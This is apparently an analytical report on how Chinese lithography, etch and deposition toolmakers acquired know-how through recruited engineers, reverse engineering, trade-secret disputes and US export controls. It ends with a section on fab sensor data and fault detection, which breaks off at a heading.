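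SMEE does seem to have learned how to build simpler machines. In November 2026 it exhibited a model of a dry platform, which has no water under the lens and prints with longer wavelengths. *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state-run Global Times, relays the company's claims that its dry machines have helped to produce more than 10 million wafers and operate over 92% of the time. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures, but they are a little easier to believe because SMEE also says its machines are still catching up with foreign ones in speed and in how accurately they align layers.

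### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The EUV project is more secret and more ambitious. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype made EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about as big as a school bus. After trying and failing to match ASML's size, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power.

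The central claims come from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. A third source and several others supported parts of the account, and Reuters checked patent filings, policy documents and auction listings. The Chinese authorities did not respond. ASML said only that copying its technology would be "no small feat". In September 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still described the machine as having produced no working chip, but it relied on the same report from December 2025.

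People close to the project said the government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but that 2030 was more realistic. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on the project.

### Recruits, graduates and second-hand parts

The team has looked first to people for know-how. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip specialists working abroad, offering signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers were prime targets because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional constraints. Two current ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. The wider drive also brought in Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source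 technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

One engineer who joined the Shenzhen project received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At the project, he recognised former colleagues from ASML who were also working under aliases. A single engineer brings what he knows about his own module, but people who have worked together may also bring some of their shared practice, such as whose measurements to trust and what to check first when two modules interfere with each other.

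Secrecy probably hinders these attempts. One source said that Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams apart and that they "don't know what the other teams work on". ASML and Cymer improved the light source by trading off changes in one part against changes in another, which is hard for engineers who may not know what the other part is.

The project also tries to recover know-how from hardware. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera at each desk records how they do it, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully earns a bonus. The recordings could preserve details that a drawing leaves out, such as the order in which someone tightened the bolts. An AI system could also learn from them, although Reuters does not report that anyone has used them that way.

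Reassembling an ASML module teaches a graduate how its finished parts fit together, but not how they were made, which tolerances could be looser, or why ASML rejected an earlier design. A film of the reassembly also records movement much better than force.

The parts come from older ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and from Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies sometimes hide who the final buyer is. Auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

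The two sources told Reuters that the prototype performed worse than ASML's machines mainly because the team had trouble getting optics as good as Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state institute, made the machine operational by finding a way to feed the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. The institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates.

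This pattern is roughly what one would expect if know-how moves with people. The project hired from ASML, which learned through Cymer how to make the light but has always bought its mirrors. A retired ASML engineer may know how accurate a mirror has to be without having polished one. But the pattern has other explanations. A team can make up for an inefficient light source by using a bigger laser and a bigger room, but it can't fix a misshapen mirror by adding space. Mirrors also take months to make, so each mistake causes a longer delay.

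### Stolen code

ASML's best-known theft case concerned a different kind of knowledge, software that adjusts the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. The case centred on XTAL, a Californian start-up. According to Reuters, ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. According to court documents, the engineer then declared bankruptcy but still does business in Beijing, with backing from the Chinese government.

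Software is one of the most codified forms of knowledge. A stolen copy of the source code runs as well as the original, and the thief doesn't need to visit its developers to learn how to make it work. Adapting the code to a new machine would still require understanding it and having measurements from that machine. The XTAL case therefore shows that ASML's files are worth stealing, but it is poor evidence about whether anyone could rebuild a light source or a wafer stage from them.

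It also shows how little the law can do once knowledge has left the company. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has trouble enforcing them across borders, and European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. Proving that an engineer used something he remembered would also be much harder than proving that he copied source code, which a court can compare with the original.

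### The machine that may have reached China

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML said this was impossible. The company said it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including 26 no longer in use, and that none was in China. It also monitors the machines online, and only ASML can transport them.

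The American government has published no evidence for the claim. People briefed on it called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The Dutch trade minister said in July that his government was not investigating.

Components would fit better with what is known about Shenzhen. If the graduates there are dismantling parts of EUV machines, those parts could have been spares or rejects that reached China from a supplier, without any of the 340 machines going missing. ASML's denial doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what ASML itself shipped.

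### Five immersion machines from Aishengna

In late July 2026 The Information, an American news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass production of immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

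Aishengna began in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. It absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Lithography engineers who had been working for rival companies may therefore be sharing what they know, which should help if their separate attempts failed for different reasons.

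The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. One unnamed source provided the company's name and described its takeover of the two teams, and company records offer some support. The production figures come from a report in The Information that cited two people familiar with the programme. Reports also disagree about whether deliveries had begun. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, but a few days later Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* described deliveries as still to come.

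Five machines a year is hardly mass production, and even 20 in 2027 would be about 12% of the roughly 170 that ASML would make that year if it expands by 30% as planned. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Chipmakers may also need many months to qualify the machines, which means showing that they work well enough for a production line. JP Morgan analysts wrote that having a few immersion machines was not the same as having machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, where results over thousands of wafers matter.

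A new scanner in a fab also has to match the ones already there, because a chip's layers may be exposed on several scanners, each with its own small distortions. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* gives the example of Nikon, whose immersion machines can compete with ASML's on their own but are hard to match to a production line set up around ASML's. China has about 343 ASML immersion machines, so Aishengna's engineers will face the same problem and will need the chipmakers' cooperation to solve it.

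Chinese toolmakers may learn more from their customers than Nikon and Canon did in the 1990s, when customers told them almost nothing. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, describes Huawei backing lithography suppliers and putting them in touch with chipmakers such as SMIC. Ahn told Korea JoongAng Daily that "accumulating technology through continuous feedback from customers is essential", and Huawei may be able to arrange that feedback.

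### Light sources from Langdao and EUVIC

Two start-ups have since shown that work on EUV light is also under way outside Shenzhen. Alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded one of them, Langdao Silex, in 2024. In October 2026 the company exhibited a source at an industrial fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. Langdao claims that the source produces more than 15 watts, has run continuously for over 100 hours, and uses 90% domestic components. It expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the technology. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has verified the claims and that the 90% might refer to the number of parts, their value or something else.

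It also suggests that Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, whereas ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after much of the light has been lost. Langdao's other figures support this. Its laser delivers 1,000 watts and its conversion efficiency is just over 2%, which gives about 20 watts of EUV light at the plasma. In ASML's 250-watt source, the laser power, conversion efficiency and dose overhead imply that about 22% of the light reached the intermediate focus. If Langdao lost a similar share, only about 3 of its 15 watts would reach that point, less than Cymer's sources delivered in customers' fabs in 2012. To deliver 15 watts there, Langdao would need a conversion efficiency of about 7%, higher than the 6% in ASML's source.

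Such a source could still help develop resists or inspect masks. Langdao has a more powerful version, but it has only shown that the principle works.

EUVIC Optics departed further from ASML's design. In November 2026 it raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures, according to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site. Its founder, Zhai Tianci, claims to have built China's first engineering prototype of a source that makes EUV light by firing a laser at tin. EUVIC plans to use solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide ones, a mirror made of many small reflectors instead of one large collector, and wider nozzles that should clog less often.

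A different design can avoid the need for a skill that a newcomer lacks. Cymer took years to learn how to keep its narrow nozzles running, and wider ones might cause less trouble. But wider nozzles usually make larger drops, and more tin means more debris. EUVIC uses hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes to protect against it. The engineers may therefore be trading a problem that ASML has solved for one that nobody has studied for long. They also can't hire anyone who has run such a source in a fab.

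Ahn thinks these announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts funding. Earlier claims have also been unreliable. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed the reports in early 2025 that Huawei was about to start trial production with EUV. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes years of rumours about domestic advances, including a claim about 5-nanometre chips that proved false.

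### Light, exposure, chips and production

Reports of a "breakthrough" can refer to very different achievements. A lithography machine has to produce light, use it to print a sharp pattern in the right place on a wafer, do this for enough layers to make a working chip, and repeat the process on thousands of wafers with few faults and little downtime. For DUV machines, producing the light is the easiest of these steps, because suitable lasers have been on sale for decades.

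| Project | Light | Exposed wafer | Working chip | Production at competitive yield and uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Yes, according to two unnamed sources | Not reported | No, as of December 2025 | No |
| Langdao and EUVIC sources | Both companies claim it | Not reported | No | No |
| Aishengna immersion machine | Yes | Probably, in SMIC's trials of Yuliangsheng's machine | Not reported | No |
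| SMEE dry machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to SMEE | SMEE claims high uptime, but its machines are slower and less accurate than foreign ones |

The only EUV milestone anyone has reported in China is generating EUV light. The American laboratories' prototype had printed patterns by 2002. If the Shenzhen machine has not done so, it is behind that prototype in this respect, even though its builders have had far more to copy.

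### What hardware, blueprints and former employees can teach

Gilli and colleagues wrote their article in response to the American claim about the missing machine, and argue that China would gain less from one than people fear. Engineers who take a machine apart can see its components and how they fit together. Blueprints would add dimensions and materials, and a former employee could explain how one subsystem works. Any of these might speed up work on a component or reveal some of the designers' choices. The engineers would still lack most of what ASML learned about making the subsystems work together, because that knowledge came from decades of tests, production failures and discussions with suppliers, and is spread over many people in many organisations.

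Gilli and colleagues add that China would face a second integration problem even if it built a complete machine. Tokyo Electron makes practically all the equipment that coats wafers with EUV resist and develops it, a few Japanese companies dominate the resist market, and two or three companies in the world make the blank masks. These suppliers and ASML have spent years adjusting their products to one another. A Chinese machine would need its own set of compatible equipment and materials, and by then ASML would have moved on to High-NA. They also point out that China has not caught up even with the immersion machines of the late 2000s.

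The prototype in Shenzhen is the best evidence against forecasts that China will need many years to catch up. It already existed in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. TrendForce quotes him as having once put China 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking. The Economist reports that even experts who doubt the 2028 target concede that China is progressing faster than they expected.

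But Fouquet was talking about the technology, and a machine that has printed no chips is still far from achieving that. When analysts asked him in October 2026 about China's advances, he replied that people had been predicting a Chinese rival for decades, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. The prototype does refute the stronger claim that outsiders could not get an EUV machine to work at all without ASML and Zeiss, but Gilli and colleagues did not claim that.

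The accounts from inside the project support both sides. The sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This implies that studying the hardware was not enough, but also that a fairly small number of people brought enough knowledge to make a difference. Gilli and colleagues accept that hired staff can help with subsystems, and recommend that governments try harder to keep such people. They also suggest encouraging China to waste its best engineers on copying technologies that it can't reproduce. This would be a serious mistake if the engineers learned more from copying than Gilli and colleagues assume.

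Their argument is also hard to test. They doubt that China can replicate the machines within "a policy-relevant timeframe", but don't say how long that is, or how large a "fraction" of the knowledge hired staff bring. They judge success by whether a machine is commercially competitive, which the Chinese government may not require. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's DUV machines by printing some layers several times, although this is expensive and causes more defects. A slow and unreliable EUV machine might be worth having too.

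Forecasts of when China will have EUV machines at commercial scale depend mostly on how much faster a follower can learn than ASML did. If the Shenzhen prototype took as long to reach commercial use as the American one of 2001, it would do so in about 2043. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which also starts from ASML's history, suggests the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion. According to New Kerala, Ahn considers a one-off demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing unlikely within ten years. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that EUV is no doubt technically feasible for China, and that China has the advantage that a commercial machine already exists.

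Koch's point is strong, since nobody has to rediscover the pre-pulse or hydrogen cleaning. However, SMEE also knew that immersion worked when it set its 2021 target, because ASML had been selling immersion machines for well over a decade. Five years after that target date, Chinese immersion machines were only starting testing. If the EUV project slips by as much, its target for working chips would move from 2028 to 2033, and competitive production would come later still.

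Aishengna's machines should test Gilli and colleagues' argument sooner than the EUV prototype will. The engineers have the parts, the customers and a proven design to follow, so they lack mainly experience of making the whole machine work well. If SMIC is using the machines for regular production by 2028, integration knowledge will look easier to acquire than Gilli and colleagues suggest.

American policy could affect how quickly Chinese companies learn. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop ASML from servicing the immersion machines it has already sold to leading Chinese chipmakers. Hardwareluxx relays an argument that this ban could backfire because Chinese companies would have to take over the maintenance. They would probably hire ASML's local specialists, and would gain detailed data from hundreds of running machines, which is the experience they now lack. The fabs already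 have trained staff and stocks of spare parts, so production would not stop at once, but nobody knows how long they could keep the machines within specification without ASML.

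## How engineer migration built China's etch and deposition toolmakers

Chinese companies have progressed much further with etch and deposition machines than with lithography. The clearest case is AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc.), which engineers from American toolmakers founded in Shanghai in 2004. About five years later, leading fabs in three Asian regions had installed its etchers. AMEC's history is good evidence that know-how can move with people, but state money, Chinese demand and American export controls also contributed to its growth.

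### From Silicon Valley to a 5-nanometre etcher

Gerald Yin was about 60 when he founded AMEC. According to the company's 2019 prospectus for its Shanghai listing, he had worked on core technology at Intel from 1984 to 1986, led the development of several etch products at Lam Research until 1991, and then held senior posts at Applied Materials for 13 years, including head of its etch business. Fifteen engineers from Silicon Valley helped him start AMEC, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). The company began with $20 million of capital, including $7 million in patented technology rather than cash.

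AMEC had 250 employees by about the end of 2007. Korczynski, in *Chinese tool firm AMEC tips equipment, strategy*, reports the company's claim that 85 of them were equipment-industry veterans and that 32 staff of director rank or above had come from the United States. Its first etcher had a standard layout, with up to three chambers that each took two wafers. It powered the plasma at two radio frequencies. The higher frequency mainly controlled the plasma's density and the lower one mainly controlled how hard its ions hit the wafer, so engineers could adjust the two separately.

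The table shows how long AMEC took to reach its main milestones. The dates of the first machines come from Cinda Securities (2021). The dates of the first repeat orders come from Silicon Semiconductor's *Continued growth*, an undated article from about two years after the first etcher's debut. AMEC announced the installation at SMIC in *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Ships Primo AD-RIE(TM) Tool to SMIC* (2012) and the Korean approval in a 2013 press release. ALD Financials' *Chinese AMEC 5nm plasma etching tools* (2018) relays a DigiTimes report about TSMC.

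| Year | Years since founding | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | First etcher |
| About 2009 | 5 | Repeat orders; etchers in five leading fabs, for 65- and 45-nanometre chips |
| 2012 | 8 | Second-generation etcher installed at SMIC for 32- and 28-nanometre chips |
| 2013 | 9 | A leading Korean memory maker approves an etcher for 20-nanometre flash memory |
| 2016 | 12 | First etcher of a second type, which creates the plasma with a coil |
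| 2018 | 14 | TSMC verifies an etcher for 5-nanometre chips |

It is unclear what TSMC's verification covered. Seven months later, China Merchants Securities wrote that customers were still testing AMEC's 7- and 5-nanometre etchers on their production lines. AMEC was also still small. At the end of 2018 it had about 650 employees, 381 of them in research and engineering, and about 1.4% of the world market for its main type of etcher.

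The team's experience did not help equally with every machine. In 2007 AMEC also introduced a machine for depositing insulating films. Korczynski thought it looked much like one from Novellus, an American company, and noted that Watkins-Johnson had distributed gas in a similar way in the 1990s. AMEC's prospectus omits this machine from its product history, and Caixin's summary dates the company's first successful thin-film machine to November 2022. AMEC had apparently dropped the earlier one, though the reason is not public.

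AMEC did better with machines that deposit the layers of an LED. It started developing them in 2010 and had a working model in 2012. They brought in less than 3% of its revenue in 2016 but 55% in 2017, and in 2018 AMEC led the world market for machines that make gallium nitride LEDs. The company had learned to build a machine outside Yin's speciality, but needed about seven years to sell it in quantity.

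### Naura, Piotech and ACM Research

The early years of China's other leading toolmakers are less well documented. Naura, the largest, took its present form in 2016 when two state-backed Beijing companies merged, so its success is weaker evidence about the effect of migration. Piotech, which specialises in deposition, started in Shenyang in 2010. By 2019 a state investment fund owned 35% of it and AMEC owned more than 10%. AMEC's prospectus shows that Piotech was still losing money in 2018. David Wang founded ACM Research in California in 1998. It mainly makes wafer-cleaning machines and does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai.

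These were all small businesses in 2018. AMEC sold 566 million yuan of etchers (about $80 million), and BOC International put Naura's and ACM's sales of chipmaking machines at the same order of magnitude. The figures for 2025 come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

| Company | Revenue | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 27.14 billion yuan | First nine months of 2025 | 41.4% |
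| AMEC | 12.4 billion yuan | 2025 | 39.2% |
| Piotech | 4.2 billion yuan | First nine months of 2025 | Not given |
| ACM Research | $901 million | 2025 | 44.4% |

If Naura and Piotech kept selling at the same rate for the rest of the year, the four companies together sold about $8.6 billion of equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sold about $18.8 billion in China alone during their 2025 financial years. The Chinese companies are also undercutting one another, which has reduced their margins.

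Growth continued in 2026, but unevenly. ACM expects revenue of $1.24 billion to $1.28 billion for the year, according to Benzinga's *ACM Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. AMEC's third-quarter revenue rose by 17% to 3.63 billion yuan, according to finanzen.at's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment A informierte über die jüngsten Quartalsergebnisse* (2026). World sales of chipmaking equipment rose by 45% in the same quarter, to $48.84 billion, according to SEMI (2026), an industry association. AMEC's revenue was only about 1% of that total and grew more slowly than the market. Applied Materials took in $9.12 billion in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in July 2026, according to RTTNews' *Applied Materials Q3 Profit Rises As Revenue Jumps 25%* (2026). That was about 17 times AMEC's third-quarter revenue.

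AMEC also makes fewer kinds of machine. *中微公司（688012）* (Wu, 2024) estimated that AMEC's products covered about a third of the equipment a chip factory needs. *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Yin wants to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment types within five years, partly by buying other companies. *Six Semiconductor Tools Target Advanced Chipmaking* (Electronics For You) describes AMEC's etcher for the deepest, narrowest holes in memory chips, which the company introduced only recently. According to Caixin's summary, Yin conceded in 2024 that Chinese technology still lagged behind foreign suppliers' in quality.

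### Why etch was easier than lithography

AMEC could buy most of what it needed, an important difference from lithography. According to its prospectus, it bought core parts from several suppliers around the world and did not depend on any one of them. Someone building an EUV machine has no comparable choice of mirror makers. Only 12 to 13% of AMEC's purchases between 2016 and 2018 came from the United States, and less than 5% of the total required an American export licence or similar arrangement. AMEC also had outside workshops make parts from its own drawings. These are AMEC's own figures, but false statements in a prospectus could have had legal consequences.

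An etcher is also easier to split into separate parts than a scanner. A chipmaker can try one chamber on one process step, measure the wafer and compare it with one from a rival's machine, without changing the rest of the production line. This gives engineers results quickly. AMEC needed 5.7 months on average from buying the materials for an etcher to the customer's acceptance, whereas Zeiss needs more than a year to make a single mirror for ASML's newest machine. AMEC's small engineering team also suggests that an etcher is a more manageable project. However, gas flow, temperature, electrical power and the condition of the chamber walls all affect the plasma, so engineers still need some integration knowledge.

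AMEC's engineers had customers willing to run trials both in China and abroad. A Korean memory maker approved AMEC's etcher in less than 12 months and then ordered more for mass production, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AMEC bags repeat orders for etch tool from Korean memory stalwart*. Foreign customers like this one could easily have bought from Lam or Tokyo Electron instead. Chinese fabs became more important later. According to TrendForce, SMIC's founder says the company has bought at least 800 machines from AMEC. Nearby customers probably made it easier for AMEC to fix faults and sell more machines, but foreign customers had already shown that the machines worked.

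Yin and his senior colleagues may also have known more about a whole product than a typical recruit does. An engineer who has taken an etcher from first sketch to mass production knows which problems appear only after months in a customer's fab. Early on, AMEC wrote ten design principles, which included making machines easy to manufacture, repair and upgrade. A team that had only built prototypes might have left these concerns until later. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen also know a great deal, but they may not know how to make the mirrors, because ASML never had to make them itself.

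The evidence for the wider choice of suppliers is the most direct. The evidence for experience is also fairly good, because AMEC had a working etcher within three years and recorded how many senior people it had hired. But neither factor's effect can be separated cleanly from the effects of other differences between etch and lithography. A fairer comparison would need a Chinese etch company with the same suppliers and customers but no engineers from abroad. Naura might come closest, but it is unclear how many of its engineers came from American companies.

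### Subsidies and protected demand

AMEC also had a lot of help from the state. It received about 403 million yuan in government grants between 2016 and 2018, equal to 39% of what it spent on research and development. In 2018 the grants were nearly twice its net profit. It carried out five national research projects, and two state investment companies owned almost 40% of its shares by 2019.

But this state money cannot explain why AMEC succeeded where SMEE struggled, because SMEE was state-backed too and had started two years earlier. Foreign investors also paid for much of AMEC's early work. The company raised more than $190 million in venture capital in roughly its first five years, from backers including Qualcomm and the venture arms of Samsung and KLA. This funding let the engineers work for years before they sold many machines, though it would probably have achieved much less without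 people who knew what to build.

Protected demand better explains AMEC's growth after 2018. Figures in the prospectus imply that its etch sales were about 470 million yuan in 2016, 290 million in 2017 and 570 million in 2018. They rose to 1.29 billion in 2020 and 4.70 billion in 2023, according to Wu. AMEC had employed experienced American-trained engineers throughout, so their arrival cannot explain the timing. Chinese chipmakers were building more fabs during those years and had more reason to worry that Washington would cut off their American suppliers. AMEC had also improved its machines and added the second type of etcher, so demand was not the only change.

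American companies had long needed permission to sell plasma etchers to China, but the US Commerce Department lifted that restriction in 2015. According to AMEC's prospectus, the department did so because AMEC could make etchers of similar quality in sufficient numbers. AMEC then had to compete at home with American machines that had become easier to buy, and its etch business grew slowly until the end of the decade.

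### What engineers took with them

Former employers have tried to prove in court that engineers took trade secrets as well as experience. Applied Materials sued AMEC in California in 2007, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, breaching contracts and competing unfairly. RTTNews' *Applied Materials, China's AMEC Settle Patent Dispute* says the defendants included several AMEC executives who had worked for Applied. Much of the case depended on a contract that gave Applied rights to former employees' inventions. Elaine Meyer (2009) reported in *Applied Materials Slaps Tech Rival With Secrets Suit* that a judge found the contract invalid under California law in May 2009, and that Applied sued again that September.

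The companies settled in January 2010. They agreed to own the disputed patents jointly, AMEC paid Applied an undisclosed amount, and both said they would collaborate in future, according to Applied Materials (2010). The settlement does not prove that AMEC developed its technology independently, although Caixin's summary claims it does. The payment and shared patents suggest that AMEC saw some risk in going to trial, but no court found that it had stolen Applied's secrets.

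Lam sued AMEC for patent infringement in Taiwan in January 2009 over two parts of the etch chamber, including a perforated ring that keeps the plasma above the wafer. AMEC's *Intellectual Property Court in Taiwan Dismisses LAM Research's Complaint* says the court found the ring patent invalid that September. Lam lost its last appeal in 2012, according to AMEC (2012). Meanwhile, AMEC had accused Lam of taking AMEC's trade secrets. AMEC announced that a Shanghai court had ordered Lam to destroy a technical document and photographs of an AMEC machine, Pan reports in *Shanghai high court rules in favour of AMEC in its IP dispute*. The final ruling came in 2023, 13 years after AMEC filed the case.

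A later dispute involves Mattson Technology, a Californian toolmaker whose parent company is in Beijing. Before leaving Applied for Mattson after many years, Canfeng Lai emailed himself files containing Applied's trade secrets, according to a California appeal court opinion by Burns. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Company Allegedly Stole from Applied Materials* reports that Lai says he wanted a record of his achievements and denies using the files at Mattson. Applied alleges that a group of employees left together and that most of them wiped their company devices first. In 2023 the appeal court ruled that Applied's lawsuit against Mattson should wait while Applied pursued Lai in arbitration, according to Proskauer's *Trade Secrets Claim Against Company Not Severable From Claim Against Employee* (2023).

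Mattson then sued Applied over two employees who had left it for Applied, and in August 2025 Mattson's parent company sued Applied in Beijing over plasma technology (Bloomberg, *US Chip-Gear Maker Sued in China Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*, 2025). None of these lawsuits appears to have produced a final judgment on whether anyone used the other company's secrets.

South Korean courts have gone further in cases about machines from SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary. SEMES developed a cleaner that uses carbon dioxide to remove cleaning chemicals from a wafer, so that the wafer dries without damage to the fine structures on its surface. *Ex-Samsung employees sentenced to jail for leaking tech to China* (Matei, 2022) reports that a court found former SEMES employees had stolen the technology needed to make 14 cleaning machines, which they sold to a Chinese company, and that they received 18 months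 in prison. In another case, executives of a SEMES competitor obtained drawings of the carbon dioxide cleaner through former SEMES staff and used them to develop machines for China. The executives argued that their own company owned the technology, but Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China* reports that the court rejected most of their defence. Several accomplices, including former SEMES employees, received sentences of one to one and a half years.

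If the Korean courts were right, people who had spent years building these machines still wanted the drawings. A drawing records hundreds of dimensions that nobody could reliably remember, while an experienced engineer can judge which ones matter and what to do when a part does not fit. These cases don't reveal how much the engineers could have built from memory, because prosecutors rarely bring a case without stolen files. They suggest that an AI system with only a toolmaker's documents would have a valuable part of the know-how but lack the judgment that made the former employees worth hiring.

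Know-how also moves from chipmakers to toolmakers. Toolmakers want to know what happens to a wafer before and after it enters their machines, but chipmakers don't always want to tell them. A former TSMC employee joined Tokyo Electron, and the toolmaker's Taiwanese subsidiary later received TSMC secrets (Taipei Times, 2026). A court ordered the subsidiary to pay TSMC NT$100 million ($3.08 million), and two former TSMC engineers went to prison, one for three years and the other for two.

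### When American service engineers left China

In October 2022 the United States restricted some work for Chinese chipmakers as well as exports of machines to them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), required "U.S. persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. A service engineer without a licence could therefore break the law by repairing a machine that the fab had already bought.

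Toolmakers reacted within days. Lam removed American engineers from its Chinese operations and told its staff in the United States to stop serving Chinese customers until further notice, according to S&P Global. Lam's chief executive said the company had "ceased shipments and support as required", according to Tech Wire Asia's *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn* (2022). KLA planned to stop sales and service to advanced fabs in China from 12 October, according to Evertiq.

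The effect on YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, could have shown how much its fabs depended on these people. YMTC tried to buy as many machines and spare parts as it could before the rule took effect. Once it did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, the company's bigger problem was that its suppliers' engineers could no longer install new machines or replace faulty parts. Nobody outside YMTC knew whether its own engineers could do the work.

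The consultancy IDTechEx expected Chinese chipmakers to struggle, writing in *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* that companies could not make advanced logic chips without suppliers' equipment, software and experienced engineers. This was too pessimistic about SMIC, which still makes 7-nanometre chips, though largely on foreign machines. There seem to be no public figures for YMTC's yield or machine downtime before and after October 2022, so we cannot say how quickly it recovered or how much production it lost.

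Even with good production figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of losing service engineers, because YMTC lost access to new machines, parts and software at about the same time. Maintenance logs would be more useful, especially for faults that YMTC had the parts to repair. If those repairs took much longer after the American engineers left, the delay would be a rough measure of what they had known. A model trained on the earlier logs could then be tested on the later faults to see whether it would have saved time.

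The withdrawal was also incomplete. The three American toolmakers still earned about a third of their revenue from China in fiscal 2025, so many fabs, particularly those making older chips, could get their machines serviced. Applied's finance chief estimated that American restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

Investors did not immediately expect Chinese toolmakers to benefit. Naura's shares fell by the maximum allowed on two consecutive days, according to Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China's Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* (2022). AMEC's etch business did not speed up at once either. Wu's figures imply that its sales grew by 55% in 2021, 58% in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Growth might have slowed more without the rule, but nothing in these figures suggests that the rule started the boom.

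The rule also made Chinese executives with American passports choose between their nationality and parts of their work. AMEC listed Yin as an American citizen in its annual report for 2022 and as Chinese in the one for 2024. By then he had run the company for two decades, and most of its staff had joined after the founders arrived. Even if he had left, the machines, the records and many of the engineers he had trained would have stayed in Shanghai.

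## Turning technicians' knowledge into sensor data and fault models

Chip factories already use software for part of a technician's job. It monitors a tool's sensor readings, raises an alarm when they look wrong, and may also suggest a cause or estimate how long a part will last. Engineers build some of their knowledge into this software when they choose what to measure, label past faults, and decide which alarms justify stopping the tool.

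### From sensors to features

An etch tool records its gas flows, pressures, temperatures, electrical power and valve positions while it processes a wafer. Some tools also analyse the plasma's light, which changes with the gases in the chamber. The sensor described in *Fault detection of plasma etchers using optical emission spectra* measures light at up to 512 wavelengths. Engineers can use it to look for etch stop, a fault in which polymer builds up on the wafer faster than the plasma removes material.

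The tool sends its data to the fab's computers through SECS/GEM, a set of industry standards that every major toolmaker supports. One standard, E5, defines the messages, and another, E37, defines how they travel over a network (Kaushik, 2026, *SemiFA*). When a wafer finishes, for example, the tool can send a numbered event with the chamber's temperature, pressure and gas flows. It also sends alarms and recipe settings. An alarm might show that the pressure left its permitted range without showing the cause.

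Software then reduces each wafer's readings to a few numbers, or features. The simplest is each sensor's average reading over the etch, which is easy to compare between wafers but can hide a brief fault. A 30% power spike that lasts one second of a 100-second etch raises the average by only 0.3%. Engineers can add features such as the peak or the spread, but they need some idea of what a fault looks like to know which ones will help.

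### A worked alarm

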